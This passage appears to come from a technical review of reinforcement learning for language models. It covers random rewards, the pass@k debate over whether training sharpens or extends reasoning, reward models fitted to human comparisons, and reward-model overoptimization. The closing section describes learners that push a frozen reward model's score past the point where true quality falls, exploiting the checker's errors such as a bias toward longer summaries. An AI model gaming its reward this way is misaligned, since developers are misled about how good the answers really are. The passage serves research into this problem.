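The best scores give a misleading picture of a typical run. When the mid-training checkpoint learned from the other checkpoint's attempts, it gained an average of 4.5 points, but nine of the 16 runs finished below the starting score. Without the run that reached 80%, the average gain would have been 0.4 points. The checkpoint improved more consistently when it learned from its own attempts, gaining an average of 13.7 points and finishing above the starting score in 13 of 16 runs.

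Only one of the experiment's six planned statistical tests gave a significant result after correction for the number of tests. When both checkpoints were trained on attempts written by the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy moved by 13.6 points on average, up or down, compared with 1.8 for the pretraining checkpoint. This shows that the mid-training checkpoint was more responsive to the same training material, which attempt quality alone can't explain. The evidence that it was more likely to improve is weaker. The experiment doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, whose analysis concerns a model that keeps training on fresh attempts of its own.

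The scores may also be misleading. Before reward training, the models often answered the question and then invented another one, and the scoring program sometimes took its number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before any new question, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%, which reversed their order. Random rewards then raised the mid-training checkpoint to an average of 38% or 39%, depending on the attempts, which was slightly below the pretraining checkpoint's starting score. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from how the model presented its answers. Mao and colleagues haven't validated this scoring rule, so it's unclear from either set of scores how much arithmetic ability changed.

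Their other experiments show that the text of the prompt matters too. The experimenters replaced each training question with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The score started at 20.5%, and in half of the 32 runs it moved by more than 10 points. The best run reached 68.5%, but eight ended at 5% or below, and the average fell to 17.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, all 32 runs finished between 14.5% and 23%. The two sets of random tokens differed slightly in other ways, but the result suggests that asking for mathematical reasoning was enough to bring out behaviour that random updates could strengthen or destroy.

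Clay and colleagues, whose work Mao and colleagues review, found something similar with real questions. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it was trained on mathematics. When it was trained on a broad collection of chatbot requests, it improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

A small number of correct marks can steer otherwise random training toward higher accuracy. Using the same mid-training checkpoint, Mao and colleagues gave correct marks for the first 50 updates and coin tosses for the remaining 450. Each update had eight attempts, so the correct marks carried at most 400 bits. Accuracy began at about 14% on average, and three of five runs finished at 54%, 62% and 90.5%. The other two reached 78.5% and 90.5% by the hundredth update, but the coin tosses then undid their gains and they fell to 1% and 3%. When they reversed the first 400 marks, so that wrong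 answers passed, no run exceeded 27.5% at any test. Five runs of each kind are too few to establish the size of the effect.

### Choosing the best run

The 80% result used some information from the key. Random rewards carried none during training, but someone had to mark the answers of all 16 finished models to find the best one. Choosing one of 16 can convey up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits about the key, which was enough to pick out a model with 80% accuracy from a group that averaged 18%. The averages in the table avoid this problem because nobody chose among the runs.

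The chosen model really was better at this kind of problem under the scoring rule used, unlike a list of lucky guesses on a leaderboard. On a test of 200 questions, chance typically shifts a score near 80% by about 3 points, far too little to explain the gap. Random updates had produced the model without the key, and four bits from the key were enough to identify it.

Information about the correct answers can also enter through the training settings. Before these experiments, Mao and colleagues did 1,224 exploratory runs with 34 combinations of settings and used the results to choose a learning rate. A choice among 34 options can carry up to 5.1 bits. This doesn't invalidate the proof, which takes the settings as given, but the full history of the experiment was not entirely independent of the correct answers.

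How often random training succeeds also roughly indicates how close the starting model was to a good one. When the mid-training checkpoint practised on its own fresh attempts, four of eight coin-toss runs finished between 59% and 77.5%. If half the possible outcomes are good, one bit is enough to find one. But Mao and colleagues also ran 200 coin-toss runs from 25 pretraining checkpoints, and none ended at 50% or higher. Even a choice among all 200, which can carry 7.6 bits, would not have found a good model. With correct marks, all four runs from the last of those checkpoints finished between 61.5% and 90.5%. Correct marks can succeed where selection fails because each mark changes what the model tries next, so later marks build on earlier ones, while selecting a finished run uses the key only at the end.

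The importance of the key therefore varies greatly from one experiment to another. On MATH-500, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math about three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On arithmetic problems, OLMo-2's individual scores, averaged over all 12 mid-training checkpoints, rose about 76 points with correct marks and less than 4 with coin tosses, though the two procedures also differed in one other setting. Correct marks were responsible for nearly all of that improvement, even though they carried at most 2,000 bits. Neither a small number of bits nor a large gain is enough to show how much the key contributed.

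Models trained on coin tosses went beyond the key in the weakest sense, because some of them became much better at questions they had not practised on. They never received the key's marks, so they couldn't learn its mistakes. None of these experiments shows a model solving a problem that its makers could not solve.

It is least clear whether these results extend to hard problems. Arithmetic word problems need methods that a model has seen many times in pretraining, so a small change can make it use them more reliably. If a problem needs a long argument that the base model almost never produces, very few small changes to the model will help, and almost every answer will be marked wrong. Training on correct marks might still teach the model such arguments in stages if it can first solve easier problems that share some of the steps. Random rewards can't teach it this way. A 208-bit change worked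 on familiar kinds of mathematics, but that doesn't show how many bits a model would need to learn to solve these harder problems.

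## Mathematics answer keys and problems the base model could not solve

Competition mathematics is a harder test of training against an answer key than arithmetic word problems are, and researchers disagree about the results. Some think reward training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Others think it can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Both sides rely mostly on the same measure, pass@k.

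### What pass@k measures

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem gets a pass from the checker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. When k, the number of attempts, is large, a problem the model rarely solves counts almost as much as one it solves reliably, so researchers use large k to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

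In practice nobody knows p, so a researcher makes n attempts and counts c successes. Putting c/n in place of p gives too low a figure on average. The standard estimate instead asks what would happen if someone drew k of the n attempts at random:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Using p = 1/4 would give 44%.

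Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A on half of its attempts and problem B on 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5% because the model now solves A on nearly every attempt. Average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56% because the model now usually fails to solve B even once in 256 attempts.

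### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models, Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama at 8 billion, with reward-trained versions of the same models. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with images.

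The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's abilities still limit what the trained model can do. People often call this effect "sharpening".

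The paper also reports perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the most typical of the base model's own solutions. Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a text. If a 1,000-token solution contains one step to which the base model assigns a probability of one in a thousand, that step raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A solution can therefore have low perplexity and still depend on a step the base model would almost never take.

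The loss of breadth was small at first and grew with training. In one run, 450 training steps raised pass@1 on the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, pass@256 stayed within about two points of the base model's, and on MATH-500 all six scored slightly higher than the base model.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well ahead of its base model across the whole range of k. The extra ability has an obvious source, because those solutions included the teacher's full reasoning.

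### Problems gained and lost

A change in pass@k doesn't show which problems a model started or stopped solving. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked this problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model did.

They mainly studied ProRL, a 2025 recipe by Liu and colleagues for unusually long reward training. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Every model they tested lost more problems than it gained, though sometimes only slightly more. Some gains and losses would appear by chance even between two batches of attempts from the same model, since a very rare success may turn up in one batch and not the other. But chance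 should produce roughly as many gains as losses. It could explain the 16 problems gained and 23 lost by a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, but not the ProRL result.

Wu and colleagues also compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards and training it on worked solutions, using the same problems. On Minerva Math, the reward-trained model led by 41% to 36% with one attempt. With 256 attempts, it solved 55% of the problems, compared with 63% for the base model and 67% for the model trained on worked solutions. The base model could therefore learn to solve more of these problems, but reward training didn't teach it to do so.

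### Why the hardest problems teach the model so little

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO leaves the weights unchanged. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time. The model would have to be given the problem about 125 times, on average, before a correct solution was rewarded, but training runs usually go through their questions only a few times.

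Meanwhile, the problems the model sometimes solves do change the weights. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when training makes one method more likely, it makes others less likely, including some that a harder problem may need. This explains both the small number of gains and the larger number of losses.

It also suggests that a developer can reach harder problems by training for longer, so that rare successes have more chances to occur, or by using easier problems to raise the success rate on the hard ones.

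### Training for longer

ProRL takes the first approach. Liu and colleagues start from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and add several measures to keep it exploring. For example, they penalise drift from a reference copy of the model, but periodically replace that copy with the current version so that the model can keep changing. They argue that earlier studies tested models on subjects the models were already good at and stopped training too soon, and that long training can produce solutions the base model doesn't reach.

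Some results from Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, support this claim. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, the trained model stayed ahead of its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. By their counts, the trained model solved 9 of the 136 mathematics problems that its starting model never solved (7%) and 39 of the 705 in other subjects (6%), so the subject made little difference for these problems. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, but this does little to show that gains come in less familiar subjects, because the starting model had also left far more problems unsolved outside mathematics.

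Their results also show that a model can improve greatly without gaining any problems. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model was right on 12% of single attempts and the ProRL model on 96%. But both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each, so none of the puzzles counted as gained or lost.

### Building hard problems from easier steps

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem on 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of its attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its attempts. Less than doubling the accuracy on each step therefore makes the model more than 350 times as likely to solve the problem.

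This also shows why a key to easy questions can be more useful than a key to hard ones. A model marked only on the whole problem needs about 1,000 attempts, on average, to pass once. If the key marks each of the ten steps separately, the model needs about two attempts per step, or 20 in all.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four invented systems of calculation, so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7. "FWD (ad) + BACK (ef)" means 3 − 33, and the answer is "BACK (ec)", or −30. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 questions that needed one operation each, and tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five.

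A base model failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of them at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on this group. The success rate on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96. After training, however, the Llama and Gemma models were worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

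Wang and colleagues describe this as a new capability, though they accept that training may not have given the models new knowledge. Their example shows why others might disagree. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the problem in 0.24% of attempts. It has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, so it would probably count as unable to solve the problem. But with 1,024 attempts, the largest number in Yue and colleagues' pass@k comparisons, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

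Other experiments disagree about whether a model that practices skills separately learns to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills did well on each, often scoring above 69%, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training taught a model to solve chains of three to five sub-problems only if it had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, even though it could solve the parts without them. The paper notes that this result is in tension with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reward training did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

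Results are more consistent when the training problems combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that including two-part problems in training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions with new structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

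One explanation that fits most of these results is that a model has to learn how to combine skills, in addition to learning the skills themselves. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment may already have known how to carry a result from one operation to the next, and so needed only to make fewer mistakes. In *OMEGA*, a model also had to work out how two different skills fitted together, and practising them separately gave it no experience of that. The multiplication is a case where the only thing missing was accuracy on the steps.

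### Moving the training problems towards the boundary

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a curriculum, in which the choice of training problems changes as the model improves. They first measured each problem's difficulty by having the model attempt it up to 256 times. They then chose ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it never solved, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them. Next, they trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to be difficult but not hopeless. They ran this procedure three times, remeasuring difficulty each time.

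They trained five models this way and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. With each model's unsolved problems counted separately, the base models left 538 unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved. They gained about six problems for every one they lost, whereas the ProRL model lost more than three for every one it gained.

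Besides the answer key, the learner had the stronger model's solutions, which showed it methods it might never have found itself. There were only about 20 per round, too few to cover most of the test problems individually, but they may have taught a more general approach. The curriculum models received both these solutions and a different choice of training problems, so the comparison with ordinary reward training can't show how much each contributed.

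The low starting scores are another reason for caution. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500 before training. The base version of that model scored 76% in Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. The two may not be the same version, and the prompts and limits on answer length may have differed. Still, a model that can solve a problem can fail all 256 attempts if it doesn't finish or format its answers properly. Training that corrects this will appear to have extended its mathematical ability.

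### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed blindly would find the answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 tries with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%.

In 8,192 tries, success would be almost certain, so a correct answer at large k does not necessarily mean that the model has solved the problem.

Lucky guesses could make a base model's abilities look broader than they are. Wu and colleagues found that reward training made final answers less varied, even when it made the choice of individual tokens more varied. A model that gives fewer different answers makes fewer lucky guesses. They report that the model ProRL started from solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems in 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the first ProRL version. Luck could account for that difference of three problems.

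Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning on GSM8K problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any working. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes were not all luck. Luck also can't explain the programming results, since a random program has almost no chance of passing a set of tests.

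*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had counted only answers, and found that the base model overtook the DAPO model on AIME 2024 given enough attempts. At least part of the disagreement about that model therefore comes from what each side accepts as a solution.

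A key that checks only answers can still favour good reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, sound attempts earn nine times as much reward on average, even though the checker never examines the reasoning. This works less well if the model has found an unsound shortcut that usually gives the right answer. CoT-Pass@K requires someone or something to judge the reasoning, and with 1,024 attempts at each problem, a judge that occasionally accepts a bad argument can cause an unsolved problem to be counted as solved.

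### Shrinking first and expanding later

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides may be right about different periods of training. Their analysis looks at one choice of token at a time. The model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If Â(v) is the amount by which token v does better than the model's current average, the expected change in its score from one update reduces to

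ηπ(v)Â(v),

where η is the size of the update and π(v) is the token's current probability. A rare token changes slowly however good it is, because the model seldom tries it.

For example, suppose a model can continue a solution in three ways. It uses a decent method 50% of the time and gets the right answer on 70% of those attempts. It uses a poor method 49% of the time and succeeds on 10%, and an excellent method 1% of the time and succeeds on 95%. The average success rate is about 41%. The excellent method beats that average by 54 points and the decent one by only 29, but the decent method's score rises about 27 times as fast because the model uses it 50 times as often. At this stage, training mostly replaces the poor method with the decent one.

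Once the poor method has almost disappeared, the model might use the decent method 99% of the time and the excellent one 1% of the time, for an average success rate of 70.25%. The decent method is now slightly below average, so training begins to shift probability towards the excellent one. Yao and colleagues call the earlier period exploitation and this one exploration, and they argue that a model's range may shrink during the first and expand during the second.

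Expansion requires the model to try the excellent method during training. If the method's probability has fallen to one in a million, a training run will probably never sample it. The method also has to succeed more often than the usual one. If the two work equally well, the answer key doesn't favor the rarer one.

The evidence that training reaches the expansion stage is weak. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 training steps. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% and did not recover. On AIME 2025 and Minerva Math, it rose slightly partway through and finished below where it started, the reverse of the predicted order. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach expansion, but the ProRL models don't settle the question either, because the second version gained 12 more problems than the first and also lost 12 more.

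Yao and colleagues suggest training only on attempts that score below their group's average. This makes failed methods less likely without reinforcing one favoured method. In their experiments, it improved accuracy while keeping much of the base model's variety.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

Zhang and colleagues looked for the places where a trained model makes different choices from its base model, rather than comparing finished answers as pass@k does. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO, and tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

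They then used the two models together to write solutions. When both models had the same most probable next token, they sampled from the base model. Otherwise, they used the trained model's most probable token. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, yet the combination scored 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training.

Some of this gain came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model start the same way raised its score to 13.2%. Later changes in wording, most of them ordinary, added another 5.2 points. Imitating the most noticeable changes didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at certain fixed points, as the trained model often did before checking its work, the score dropped to 4.5%.

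They also tested literal sharpening, using a sampling method that makes the base model's likely outputs even more likely. On MATH-500 this recovered 18% of the improvement from training, and on AIME it gave no consistent gain. The method also produced more unfinished and repetitive answers, so a better version might recover more. Still, the result suggests that reward training did more than strengthen the base model's existing tendencies, because it changed which token was most likely at some important points.

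With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not quite over the base model. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced. The result does suggest that the trained model's choices are useful on more problems than its own pass@256 indicates, since they worked better when the base model supplied more variety around them.

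### What "could not solve" means

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can in principle produce any solution that fits within its length limit. If "could not solve" means that a correct solution had a probability of zero, then no kind of training, including reward training, ever enables a model to solve a new problem.

Researchers therefore have to choose a number of attempts, and their choices differ.

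| Study | Attempts without success before training | What happened after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 128 | 22.6% of such problems became solvable |
| Cai and colleagues | 256 | Gained 226 problems, lost 38 |
| Yue and colleagues | 128 to 1,024 | Few or no problems gained, more lost |
| Wu and colleagues, second ProRL version | 1,024 to 16,384 | Gained 48 problems, lost 175 |

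The studies that allow fewer attempts report more new abilities, but they also used different training methods and problems, so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues would probably say the base model already had some of the abilities that Wang and colleagues count as new. Nobody disputes that the ProRL model went from solving graph-colouring puzzles on 12% of attempts to solving them on nearly every attempt, but Yue and colleagues would probably say the base model already had that ability too.

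Which definition is more useful depends on whether a checker will be available after training. A success rate of one in 1,000 may be good enough for a model that writes programs if a set of tests can pick out the one that works. The same rate is of no practical use to someone who asks a mathematics question without having the key, because they can't tell the correct answer from the 999 wrong ones. For that person, a rise from 0.1% to 35% turns a model that can't solve the problem into one that often can.

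Other disagreements are factual, and further experiments could settle them. It isn't yet clear whether much longer training would restore models' ability to solve the problems they lose, or when practice on separate skills is enough for a model to combine them. Researchers could also run the curriculum experiment without the stronger model's solutions, and compare more models by their reasoning as well as their answers.

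All the problems in these tests had known answers, so the models solved nothing that the people who wrote the keys could not. The models did go beyond their training keys in the weaker sense of answering new questions. The composition experiment is the clearest example, because its key held only the answers to single operations and the models worked out the longer calculations themselves.

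## A frozen reward model learned from human comparisons

Nobody can write an answer key for "summarise this post well", because too many summaries are good, and nobody has a rule for judging them. But people can compare two summaries and say which is better. A reward model is a network trained on such choices to score answers. Once its weights are frozen, it can serve as the checker.

### From choices to scores

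The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For language models, developers often start from a copy of the model they want to train and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number.

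The finished network contains what it learned from the comparisons and what the original model learned in pretraining. It will score any answer. A sudoku checker is right about every grid, but a reward model's score for an answer unlike any that people have compared is only a guess about what they would have preferred.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

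The researchers, who acted as the raters, could recognise a backflip but could not practically demonstrate one, because they would have had to control the robot's joints from moment to moment. They could also specify one only imperfectly. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they spent two hours writing a scoring formula, and the robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than the robot trained on their comparisons.

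OpenAI counts the feedback as about 900 bits. Raters could also declare a tie or decline to compare, so the strict limit is two bits per pair. The feedback conveyed the goal but didn't explain which forces make the robot flip. The learner found that out from the simulator, which calculated the result of every movement over about 70 hours of simulated experience. The raters saw only about one hour of this, in 900 pairs of two-second clips, and the reward model scored the rest. The learner therefore gained a skill that the reward model didn't contain.

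In the standard versions of some simulated robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings so that the simulator wouldn't also convey information about the goal. But they kept collecting comparisons and updating the reward model throughout training, so the backflip isn't a clean example of learning from a fixed checker.

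Reward models also work for language. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained against a reward model outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised learning. OpenAI's labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. So the model surpassed the people who wrote those summaries, though not necessarily the labellers whose choices trained the checker.

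### Why not fit the comparisons directly?

A language model has no simulator to learn from, because adding a word to a text only makes the text longer. Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this makes the success of reward models puzzling. By the data processing inequality, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons and its starting model do, and using it to score the learner's own attempts adds none. Yet training through a reward model usually works better than fitting the learner directly to the comparisons, which is what Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does.

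Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, the reward model makes no difference. Suppose training looks for the learner with the highest average score plus entropy, where the entropy term favours variety. The best possible learner gives each answer y to a prompt the probability

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = log π(y) + log Z. Since Z is the same for every answer to the prompt, it cancels when we subtract one score from another:

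r(A) − r(B) = log π(A) − log π(B).

The Bradley–Terry formula therefore works equally well with the learner's log-probabilities in place of scores. If every reward model that training could find corresponds to a possible learner, and vice versa, both methods search the same options for the best fit to the same data. If both find it, they produce the same learner. A second theorem extends this result to the common practice of keeping the learner close to a reference model, provided the best fits are within the learner's range.

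The experiments gave a different result. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and loss function for both methods. To train through a reward model, they had the learner write 25 summaries of each post and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair for DPO. The table shows the share of summaries that GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred to a human-written one.

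| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None on comparisons | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct fitting | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct fitting, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Through a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Direct fitting, then through a reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

After the smaller model was fitted directly to the comparisons, a second pass through them raised its result by 2.5 points, while using a reward model fitted to the same comparisons raised it by 9.6 points.

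### Is checking simpler to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a simple function may be enough to judge a summary, while writing a good one takes a complicated function. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the comparisons can be enough to learn a good judge before they are enough to learn a good writer. The next stage of training then only has to find the writer that does best according to that judge. In the formula for random examples, this amounts to reducing |H|, the number of rules the learner has to choose among. The learner gets no new information about preferences, but it makes better use of the comparisons.

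Some of their results support the idea that judging is simpler than writing. When picking the best of up to 25 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a much smaller reward model did nearly as well as one of that size. Reward models larger than the learner gave no clear benefit.

They also tried tasks where judging a summary should be no simpler than writing one. When the summaries were only two words long, training through a reward model raised the result from 21.9% to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than on full summaries. Another test scored each summary by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts the words it shares, in order, with a hidden human-written summary. To apply this score exactly, a judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Training through a reward model gave no improvement on this test, as the average score went from 0.354 to 0.352.

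GPT-4o, not people, made the comparisons in the two-word test, but this probably doesn't explain the missing gain, because training through a reward model still added 8.4 points on full summaries when GPT-4o made the choices. The ROUGE-L test is weaker evidence, because a reward model without access to the hidden summary is bound to be inaccurate, and nobody would expect an inaccurate one to help.

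Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations. If the extra summaries helped by making the search easier, more of them should help more, but nearly tripling the number of prompts added only about half a point. They say they failed to falsify their own hypothesis. That cautious wording is fair, since their experiments cover one kind of task and fairly small models.

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, also find an advantage for training with a checker, without assuming that checking is easier to learn. They compare a learner that imitates n correct expert solutions with one that uses marks on n attempts by the base model. Each attempt can be up to H tokens long and earns a point for every token left when it reaches the answer, so faster solutions score higher.

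In the worst case, the imitator's shortfall is of order H/√n, while that of a simple method that uses marks is of order H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, ignoring constants, the imitator loses 100 points and the learner with marks loses one. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap grows as √H.

The result assumes that the base model's solutions vary widely and that the model has a reasonable chance of beating its own average. A learner that imitates solutions has to reproduce differences in length and style that don't affect correctness, while a learner trained on marks benefits from the variety because the marks show which attempts are better. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the models they examined, and their experiments on mathematics agreed with the theory.

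The theorem covers only experts whose solutions are fairly close to what the base model would write. A much stronger teacher can supply methods that the base model lacks, so the theorem does not conflict with the finding that models trained on worked solutions could solve a wider range of problems than reward-trained ones.

### Higher scores and worse answers

If training pushes a reward model's score high enough, the answers start to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models from the GPT-3 family. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against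 the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the learner, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of an answer y before and after, KL is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the optimised learner gives. With d = √KL, true quality R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

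R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n, the learner writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which gives KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. R is the improvement in the gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. The coefficient α is the initial rate at which true quality improves per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that rate falls. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

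For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching that distance requires choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The two distances aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning changes the model much more for the same improvement.

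Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing.

Random error in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any rise in the score is then real, so true quality keeps improving, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues associate this kind of loss with α. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the learner moves away from the answers in the comparisons, which Gao and colleagues think accounts for most of β. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep giving them higher scores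 after extra length has stopped helping. The summarising models in OpenAI's experiment ended up writing the longest summaries allowed, though the labellers did tend to prefer longer ones.

Training past the peak therefore teaches the learner the checker's mistakes rather than helping it overcome them. A developer could stop at the peak, but the reward model's score is still rising at that point, so finding the peak requires judgements from outside the training loop.

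### How far more comparisons help

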